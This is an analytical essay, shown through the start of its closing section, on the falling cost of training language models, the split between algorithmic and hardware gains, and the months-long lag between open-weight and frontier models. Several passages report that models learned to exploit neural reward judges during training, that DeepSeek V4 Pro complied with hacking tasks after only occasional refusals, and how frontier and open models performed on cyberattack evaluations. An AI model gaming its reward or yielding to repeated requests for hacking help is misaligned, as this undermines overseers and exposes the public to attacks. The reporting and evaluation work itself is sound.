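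Gundlach's own division is quite different. For an earlier replication by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024, it gives a 10-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 3-fold from needing fewer FLOP and about 2.25-fold from everything else. That would give chips more than half the credit. But the hardware figure uses a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, twice its ordinary 16-bit peak. With the ordinary peak, the hardware gain is 5.5-fold and the remainder is about 4.5-fold, the same as the utilisation gain in the table. Most of the remaining difference between the two divisions comes from the runs themselves, because the 2024 run needed several times more FLOP than the 2026 one.

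Since 2024 the chips have hardly mattered. The 2024 and January 2026 runs both used H100s at similar prices, yet the second cost about a ninth as much. (The comparison is rough, since the earlier run had to match GPT-2 on one test and the later one on a set of 22.)

The record kept falling after January, still on eight H100s. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and a slightly larger model cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.91, and doubling the amount of text processed at each step cut it to 2.76. A new dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, then cut it to 2.02 hours. Karpathy had already tried several other datasets, all of which made the results worse. A batch of changes found by an AI research program reduced the time to 1.80 hours by 9 March.

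At $24 an hour for the server, that last run cost $43, a thousandth of the 2019 cost. All of the saving between January and March came from methods and data. Rental prices then rose, and at the median advertised H100 price in mid-October, $3.53 an hour, the same run would have cost $51. The *nanochat* project page puts the two-hour version at about $15 on spare capacity that the provider can reclaim at any time, so the choice of rental contract can affect the cost more than months of research.

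Whether a run beats GPT-2's score also depends partly on chance. When Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times with identical settings, the average score beat GPT-2's, but three of the runs fell short. This variation has little effect on a 600-fold fall, but it matters when comparing records that differ by 5%.

GPT-2 is very small by current standards and fits on one server. A frontier run has to coordinate thousands of chips, which makes high utilisation harder to reach. It also benefits more from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Algorithms' share of the saving could therefore be larger at the frontier, but no published pair of training costs is good enough to check this.

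### Gains that need both a chip and a method

Utilisation accounts for a quarter of the GPT-2 saving, and it is hard to assign to either chips or algorithms. Engineers raised utilisation by writing better software, but part of the gain comes from the hardware, because eight H100s in one server spend less time exchanging data than 32 older units do.

The 8-bit record shows how a table like the one above can mislead. An H100's peak speed doubles in 8 bits, so the table would show a twofold gain from chips. But training time fell by only 4%, because some of the work can't use the faster circuits and each training step was of slightly lower quality. Lower utilisation in the table would then have to cancel nearly all of the gain from chips. DeepSeek's 8-bit training raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

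Studies that count only FLOP miss the gain from faster attention code. Flash Attention performs essentially the same calculation as ordinary attention, but it saves time by keeping intermediate results in the small, fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic circuits, which avoids many slow transfers to and from main memory. It doesn't reduce the FLOP needed or change the chip's peak speed. The version that nanochat uses is written for the H100's generation of chips, and on other chips nanochat falls back to a standard routine.

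Even the choice of network design depends on the hardware. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves most of a GPU idle, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. The transformer has a large advantage in FLOP and probably a larger one in dollars, but the extra advantage would disappear on a computer that did one operation at a time. Nanochat also has tables of about 150 million additional parameters that the model looks up instead of multiplying. They add almost nothing to the FLOP count but are practical only because an H100 has plenty of memory.

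Running new methods on old machines and old methods on new machines would help separate the effects of algorithms and chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues describe such an experiment with programs that solve logic puzzles. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so algorithms and chips were about equally important. The same test would be awkward for language models because the newest methods are designed for the newest chips.

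When a gain needs both a chip and a method, whichever is added second gets all the credit, so averaging the two orders gives each half. Splitting the utilisation gain for GPT-2 this way puts the algorithms' share of the total saving at about 60%. Their share would be 71% if the whole utilisation gain were credited to algorithms, and 48% if it were credited to chips. The 60% and 48% figures depend on the guess about GPT-2's FLOP, but the 71% does not.

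### Why the best models get better

Performance at the frontier depends on effective compute, which is the product of three things:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cottier and colleagues found that spending on the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. If FLOP per dollar also rises 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. On a log scale, spending accounts for 38% of this growth, better chips for 15%, and algorithms for just under half. At the same rates, algorithms account for a larger share, 77%, of the fall in the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability, because that calculation leaves out spending growth.

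Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2014 to 2023. They estimated that pretraining methods improved 22,000-fold while physical compute grew about a million-fold, so compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Their compute figure looks somewhat high, because compute that doubles every six months grows 260,000-fold in nine years and needs ten years to grow a million-fold. Using 260,000 instead only lowers compute's share to 56%.

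They also divided up the improvement in individual models using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that applies the averaging idea to any number of causes. They changed the older model's characteristics to those of the newer model one at a time, noting how much the prediction error fell at each step. They then repeated this for every possible order and averaged the results.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves that give a loss of 5.26 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP and 2.73 for a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer lowers the loss by 0.54 if done before raising the compute, and by 0.51 if done afterwards. The switch therefore accounts for about 21% of the total reduction in loss, and the added compute accounts for the other 79%.

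The order matters much more if the gain is measured in compute instead of loss. On the same curves, using the transformer is equivalent to multiplying compute by 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and by 1,300 at 10²² FLOP. Its share of the total gain, measured in logarithms, is 13% if it is counted before the increase in compute and 34% if it is counted after. Much of the transformer's benefit appears only at large scale, so part of the gain depends on having both the method and the compute.

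The version in *Algorithmic progress in language models* has four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. That makes 24 possible orders. It measures the fall in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The table combines the four into two groups. (An RNN, or recurrent neural network, is the older family of designs from which the LSTM came.)

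| Older and newer model | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithms' share is smallest for the later pairs, which they attribute to developers greatly increasing compute after about 2018 while methods kept improving at roughly the old rate. They found no sign that this rate had slowed.

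These shares come from the fitted formula, so they have the same problems. If Whitfill is right about the direction of the bias, even the small share for algorithms is too large. But the formula also leaves out the reasoning models that came later.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI itself. In November 2026, its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5. Base models have finished pretraining but not post-training. Pachocki argued that developers should use the measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

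*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

Better training methods could explain this, but so could more compute. On LessWrong, a user called gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With that research ready and plenty of unused compute, OpenAI could make several large improvements in quick succession. gw called this the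 "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it was definitely true.

The data give this explanation some support. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, had a loss close to that of GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025. Part of the steep fall in 2026 therefore took OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached a year earlier by making a model bigger.

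If the research did pile up for two years, it makes sense to spread the 2026 gains over those years too. From February 2024 to November 2026, the two fitted lines give an average fall of about 0.06 a year, which is still faster than 0.022, but by less than a factor of three. If the gains came from a backlog, the curve should flatten again when the backlog runs out, whereas a lasting increase in the rate of discovery should keep it steep. Nine months of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

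The bend could also be partly a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspected. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it acknowledged was small. The small size is less of a problem because every model was tested on the same sample, so a few unusually easy files would help them all. A change in the training data is harder to rule out. A developer that adds more code to its training text will probably lower the model's loss on code, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

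A change in how text is divided into tokens may also distort the curve. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that does this, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are 10% longer on average, an equally good model makes about 10% fewer predictions, but its loss on each is about 10% higher. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the early part of the curve could understate progress. Nanochat avoids the problem by measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token. The 2024 tokenizer change can't explain why the curve became steep in 2026, however, so better methods and resumed scaling are more likely to be the main causes.

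### From loss to compute

Neither explanation can be tested from the loss curve alone. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis.

Consider a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76, about what a year at the new rate would bring. It means that the typical probability a model gives to the right token rises from 40% to 47%. To find out how much extra compute would produce the same fall under the old methods, one needs a scaling law for compute:

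L = E + k × C^(−γ)

As in the earlier curves, E is the loss that compute can't remove. The exponent γ determines how quickly the rest falls, and k cancels out:

compute multiple = ((0.91 − E) ÷ (0.76 − E))^(1/γ)

OpenAI's values for E and γ aren't public, so the ones in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed E | Assumed γ | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 37-fold |
| 0 | 0.15 | 3.3-fold |
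| 0.4 | 0.15 | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 82-fold |

The same points on the chart are therefore consistent with either a modest gain or an enormous one. A higher E implies a larger gain, because less of the remaining loss is removable and each cut takes more compute. The size of the acceleration at the bend is similarly uncertain. It was more than sevenfold if the loss was already near its minimum in 2026, and less if bigger models made each cut easier for some other reason.

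Knowing E and γ would give only the growth in effective compute. Separating the contribution of methods also requires knowing how much physical compute grew. Suppose OpenAI's physical compute grew 3.4-fold over the year, because spending grew 2.4-fold and computation became 1.4 times cheaper. If effective compute grew 37-fold, methods contributed a factor of 11, or about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. If it grew 10-fold, methods contributed a factor of 3, or slightly under half. But if physical compute had also grown 10-fold, methods would have contributed nothing.

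The curve also leaves out post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. So OpenAI's models became much more capable from 2023 to late 2025, while its curve was nearly flat.

### Anthropic's compute ceiling

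Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with the company's loss curve and some information about compute (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute remained perhaps the most important resource for research.

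Grok-3 had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate in February 2025. Much better Claude models came out in 2026 and used less than that. At the spring 2026 price of a B200 and 35% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $130 million. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee confirmed that the 10²⁶ FLOP figure includes post-training, so the company hasn't just moved the compute to a stage that it doesn't count.

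But "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of training, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. The answer matters most for those models. The limit also doesn't show how fast compute grew. Anthropic's runs could have grown ninefold, from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without passing it.

METR saw some of Anthropic's unpublished data for a separate review of how quickly the company's models were improving. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pace had increased, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. This is better evidence for Kaplan's view than the ceiling is, though outsiders can't check it because METR could publish very little of the data. When dprkay redrew the chart, the scores fitted a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed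 by a rise about 1.6 times as steep as before. Compute could still have caused that jump, even if its growth had not sped up.

Kaplan's conclusion and the finding of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that scaling accounted for most of the improvement can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied pretraining loss up to 2023, a period when developers were increasing compute very quickly, while Kaplan is describing recent gains in overall capability, including those from reinforcement learning. The balance also differs between companies, since OpenAI's gains in 2026 may owe more to resumed scaling than Anthropic's do.

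Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 helped about as much as tripling the compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also a guess, a developer with those methods could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP, while one without them would still need the full amount.

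## How long a follower needs to match a leader

Suppose a leader spends $500 million on training a model and a rival has $20 million. If the cost of reaching that ability falls g-fold a year, it is $500 million ÷ g^T after T years. The follower can afford to match the model once this has dropped to $20 million. Solving for T gives

waiting time = ln(leader's cost ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly fold fall in cost)

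The leader's cost is 25 times the follower's budget, and ln 25 is 3.22.

| Yearly fall in cost | What is improving | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Chips only | 9.6 years |
| 4.2-fold | Chips, and methods at 3-fold a year | 2.2 years |
| 8.4-fold | Chips, and methods at 6-fold a year | 1.5 years |
| 22-fold | Chips, and methods at the 16-fold catch-up rate | 1.0 year |

Because the formula uses logarithms, even a large budget increase saves relatively little time. If training costs fall 4.2-fold a year, a follower that doubles its budget from $20 million to $40 million saves about six months, the same as one that goes from $2 million to $4 million. A 38% rise in chip rents, like the one in the winter of 2025–26, would delay either follower by less than three months if it lasted.

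### The access effect and the performance effect

This formula holds the follower's budget fixed, as does the simplest version of Pilz and colleagues' model. That version has three groups: large investors in compute, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research teams. Everyone gets each efficiency gain at the same time, and nobody can use an AI model they did not train. A new ability, "Capability X", appears once an AI model's performance passes some threshold.

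A large investor reaches a given capability first. In what is called the access effect, the cost then falls until a moderately funded company can afford the same capability, and eventually an individual can too. If the large investor spends $500 million and the cost falls 4.2-fold a year, a company with $20 million waits 2.2 years and a small team with $100,000 waits 5.9 years.

The performance effect benefits the leader over the same 2.2 years. By the end, the same $500 million trains a model that would have cost $12.5 billion at the start. The follower now has Capability X, but the leader still has 25 times as much effective compute and has probably found other abilities. Falling costs therefore help each ability spread, but they don't necessarily close the gap between developers.

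The gap does close if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A leader can hardly improve on that, so every later fall in cost helps only the developers behind it. A device that recognises a fixed set of voice commands has a similar practical ceiling. General-purpose models are further from a ceiling, although they may already be close to one on some of the tasks customers give them.

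### When both budgets grow

Actual budgets don't stay fixed. Suppose the leader and follower both raise their spending k-fold a year, the follower always spends a share f of what the leader spends, and improvements reach the follower d years late. The leader's effective compute at time t is then proportional to k^t × g^t, and the follower's to f × k^t × g^(t−d). The lag is the extra time the follower needs to reach the leader's level:

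lag = [ln(1/f) + d ln g] ÷ (ln k + ln g)

A value of 0.1 for f is realistic for some followers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Those figures cover all of their compute, and the ratio for a single training run could differ. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, cost falls 4.2-fold a year, and improvements arrive half a year late, the top of the formula is 2.30 + 0.72 and the bottom is 0.88 + 1.44, so the lag is about 1.3 years. With no delay, it would be 1.0 year.

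Faster progress shortens the lag even when the leader's relative advantage stays the same. If the cost fell 8.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, with no delay, the lag would drop from 12 months to 9. The leader would still have ten times the follower's effective compute because both developers would progress faster, but the follower would reach the leader's current level sooner.

If improvements reach the follower half a year late, its lag can shorten while it falls further behind in effective compute. When the rate of improvement rises from 4.2-fold to 8.4-fold a year, the lag falls from 16 months to 13, but the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from about 20-fold to 29-fold, because the follower misses more improvement in the same half-year. A shrinking lag in months is therefore weak evidence that followers are catching up in any other sense.

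These figures illustrate how the quantities interact and are not a forecast. The formula assumes that cheaper chips and better methods both reach the follower late, although a follower can often buy the same chips as the leader. If only the methods arrive late, the estimate falls from 1.3 years to 1.2. The formula also assumes that the follower's budget keeps pace with the leader's, but leaders' spending has often grown faster.

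The formula also leaves out the cost of experiments and staff, chip shortages, distillation, leaks, and methods that save less at a small scale than at a large one. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, followers can match that model immediately. The formula treats ability as a single quantity, although followers catch up faster in some subjects than in others.

### Measured lags

Outsiders rarely know a developer's budget, but they can test its models. Most studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. The best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are now nearly the same. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, found almost identical results for all open models and for Chinese ones alone since July 2024. Before that, Chinese models were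 clearly further behind.

Epoch AI measures the lag on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and lists its newer studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI (2026) and a later Chinese model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested hacking ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest figures, from 3 December, are those of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

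| Source | Measure | Follower and what it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight model, best model overall | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model, best closed model | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | ECI, since 2023 | Best Chinese model, best American model | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
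| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | GLM-5.2, GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3, best closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Time since closed models had the same score | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon's Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

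The estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag in different ways. For each day of its study period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores repeatedly and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

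This rule favors the follower, since a model that is probably worse can still count as a match. Noisier scores also shorten the measured lag. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The measured lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Kimi was eight months behind counting from the release of GPT-5, which it had matched, or five months behind counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not. Epoch AI's rule is closer to the second method, and CAISI's comparisons with named models are closer to the first.

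The gap in points doesn't depend on the matching rule. It averaged 8 points from January to May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure and CAISI's eight months are therefore closer than they look.

CAISI puts models and tests on one scale, much as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, but it estimates the difficulty of each task and gives each field of knowledge equal weight. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±28 points. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. The intervals are narrow compared with the gaps between the scores, but they don't include the uncertainty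 from the choice of tests.

That choice probably explains part of why the gap shrank from eight months in May to six in July. The July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been weak, and added a test of writing software exploits. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven benchmarks outside hacking. Yet the May evaluation matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, while the July evaluation matched GLM-5.2 with a model released four months after GPT-5.

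Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the shortest recent lag in the table. These lags are uncertain because they depend on scores, which are inexact, unlike release dates. A slightly lower score can match an open model to an older closed model, which lengthens the lag. The 177 days for Ergo, an American open-weight model that Amazon released that week, is more typical of the 2026 results.

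### Training for the test

DeepSeek's own results imply a much shorter lag than CAISI found. In those results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI based its eight-month estimate on tests it chose before seeing the results, including two that are not public.

| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
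| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on the two public tests but trails it by about 16 points on the other two. Part of the reason is that scores on the public tests are close to the maximum. When every model scores above 90%, a better model can't lead by much, so a follower can seem to have caught up when it hasn't.

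The other likely reason is that developers train for public tests. Test questions can get into the training text by accident, or a developer can train the model on similar problems. It can also try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. Each of these raises the score more than it improves the model's ability on new work.

Small distortions in benchmark scores can change the estimated lag. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose by about one point a month. At that pace, a follower that gains two extra points from benchmark-specific training will look about two months closer to the leader than it is. Leaders also train for benchmarks, so the error depends on how much more the follower does this than the leader.

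*How far behind are open models* measures this effect across 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

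In about 110 such comparisons, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The public and private sets share no benchmarks but show the same trend, which makes it more believable. The analysis includes speculation that the gap is even larger on real work, because leading companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

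The private results may overstate the lag, though. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions can perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which may have helped its models cross thresholds early. Many benchmarks also lack results for some important models, and the researchers relied largely on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which comparisons were still fair.

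Hosting problems are unlikely to explain CAISI's result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern as V4 Pro. Its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it at 42% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

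Assessments of a single model can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its claim on a ranking by the evaluation company Arena, in which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites. But according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), on the 35 benchmarks listed by K3's developer, Moonshot, K3 beat the older Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on only 12.

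UK and US government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3's overall hacking score is imprecise because it is based only on those 41 tasks, but the gap is large on both tests.

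These results are compatible because building web pages and breaking into networks are different skills, and a follower can match the leader in one while remaining well behind in the other. A single ranking therefore isn't enough to show that a lead is gone.

### Comparing the lags with the formula

Most of the measured lags are between three and ten months, while the formula gave 16 months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. The formula can be worked backwards from the shorter lags to find what would produce them, keeping f at 0.1 and spending growth at 2.4-fold and assuming no delay.

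| Lag | Yearly fall in cost needed |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 7-fold |
| 8 months | 13-fold |
| 6 months | 42-fold |
| 4 months | 420-fold |

The eight-month figure is plausible. If chips account for 1.4-fold of the annual fall in cost, methods have to improve about 9-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold with post-training included. A 420-fold fall is not plausible. If the true lag is only four months, followers must be spending more than a tenth of what the leader spends on comparable models, or learning directly from the leader's models. If they are doing neither, the benchmarks overstate how well the followers' models perform.

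In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index, slightly below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The comparison suggests that a follower can nearly match a six-month-old model with around a tenth of the compute, at least on benchmarks.

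A richer follower should need less time. For a follower with the leader's full budget and a half-year delay, the formula gives a lag of under four months. Meta, which can afford to spend on the leaders' scale, released Muse Spark in April 2026 with a score of 155.1, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. This is only one example, and the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them.

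The agreement at eight months is encouraging, but it is not an independent test because the fast catch-up rates and the lags come from much the same models and benchmarks. Training models to do well on those benchmarks would distort both estimates in the same direction.

### Time to prepare for a dangerous ability

The lag also determines how much time passes between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread, which Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. They expect large investors to encounter most dangerous abilities first, which gives governments a chance to learn about them from a few companies before many others can reproduce them. The period begins only when the leader notices what its model can do. If the lag is eight months and testing misses the ability for three, defenders have five months left.

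The best evidence is on hacking. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. In long simulated attacks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, from almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because there are fewer of them. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI concludes that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's most advanced hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

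But AISI's figure describes gaps that followers have already closed. Defenders want to know how long the current gap will last, which nobody can observe yet. It will last as long as the earlier ones only if progress is steady. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps on the same schedule.

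The early signs are mixed. Three months after those jumps, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. By October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its hacking index. GLM-5.3 could already do serious damage if misused. Epoch AI found it could turn published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet been sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

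Faster progress shortens the critical period even if the leader's advantage in effective compute stays the same. A leader can still use its stronger model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models find them, but defenders have fewer months to do so. Pilz and colleagues warn that this kind of defence may not work in biology, where a stronger model might be unable to find a cure for a poison that a weaker one designed.

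Individuals can get a matching model sooner than the cost of training suggests. If that cost falls 4.2-fold a year, someone with $100,000 would have to wait 5.9 years to train a match for a $500 million model. But they can download an open-weight model as soon as a richer follower releases one, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The developer can't recall a model after releasing its parameters, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI hardly needed to remove V4 Pro's, because the model refused hacking tasks only occasionally and complied when asked again.

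Some dangerous abilities may not need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a specialised model that took little compute to train, about 10²⁰ FLOP. At the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, that much compute costs around $160. If a similarly small model could help design a biological weapon, a developer would still need the right data and expertise but wouldn't have to wait for training to get cheaper.

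## How efficient training methods reach rivals

When Nvidia releases a faster chip, everyone who can buy or rent it immediately gets cheaper computation. Shortages and export controls exclude some buyers, but nobody has to understand the chip's design to benefit from it. A better training method, however, stays inside the company that found it until the company publishes it, a rival copies or rediscovers it, or an employee takes the knowledge to a new job.

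This delay, the d in the formula for a follower's lag, means that a follower needs more compute to match the leader. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a follower that gets them six months late needs 1.7 times the leader's compute to train an equally good model at the same time. If they improve tenfold a year, it needs 3.2 times as much. If the leader's methods never reached the follower and it invented none of its own, it would gain only from cheaper chips. In the earlier example, relying on cheaper chips alone lengthened the wait from 2.2 years to 9.6.

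### Papers and technical reports

Rivals can learn a method from a good technical report within months. In May 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team described a cheap way to train small models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The small model attempts a problem, and a larger model scores every token of the attempt. About five months later, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the result and described its work in *On-Policy Distillation*. Xiaomi and Z.ai then used the technique in their 2026 models.

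The method had been public for well over a year before Qwen3 made it popular. Thinking Machines Lab credits two research papers from 2023 with the idea. Qwen's report added evidence that it worked on a widely used family of models, and a figure for how much it saved. Such evidence helps rivals choose which methods to try, since many published ideas don't work at scale and they can't try them all.

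DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model R1 is unusually detailed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the learning algorithm, the rewards and the order of the training stages. The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, also explains why DeepSeek checked mathematics and code answers with fixed rules instead of a neural network. DeepSeek had found that models learn to exploit neural judges in long training runs, and knowing this could save a rival an expensive mistake.

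Rivals mostly don't get the training data. DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers to train one of its reward models and 106,000 labelled prompts to train another. It explains how it made this data, but a rival still has to make its own. The researchers think the method depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute, all of which a rival has to find for itself. The missing data may be the most valuable part, since better data gave most of the gains in the small-scale retraining experiments.

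### Open weights and code

Developers who download an open-weight model can train it further or use its outputs to train their own. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller reasoning models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's solutions. Building on other people's models is common. On one public leaderboard of open models, 770 entries came from 211 base models.

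A rival can copy a released model's design from its files, but the files don't contain the training data or show how to make the next model. A company that only adapts released models also has to wait for each new release.

Published code is more useful for learning how to train models. The Muon optimizer first appeared in the nanoGPT speedrun in October 2024. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, released nine months later, but had to modify it to keep such a large run stable.

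### Staff and rediscovery

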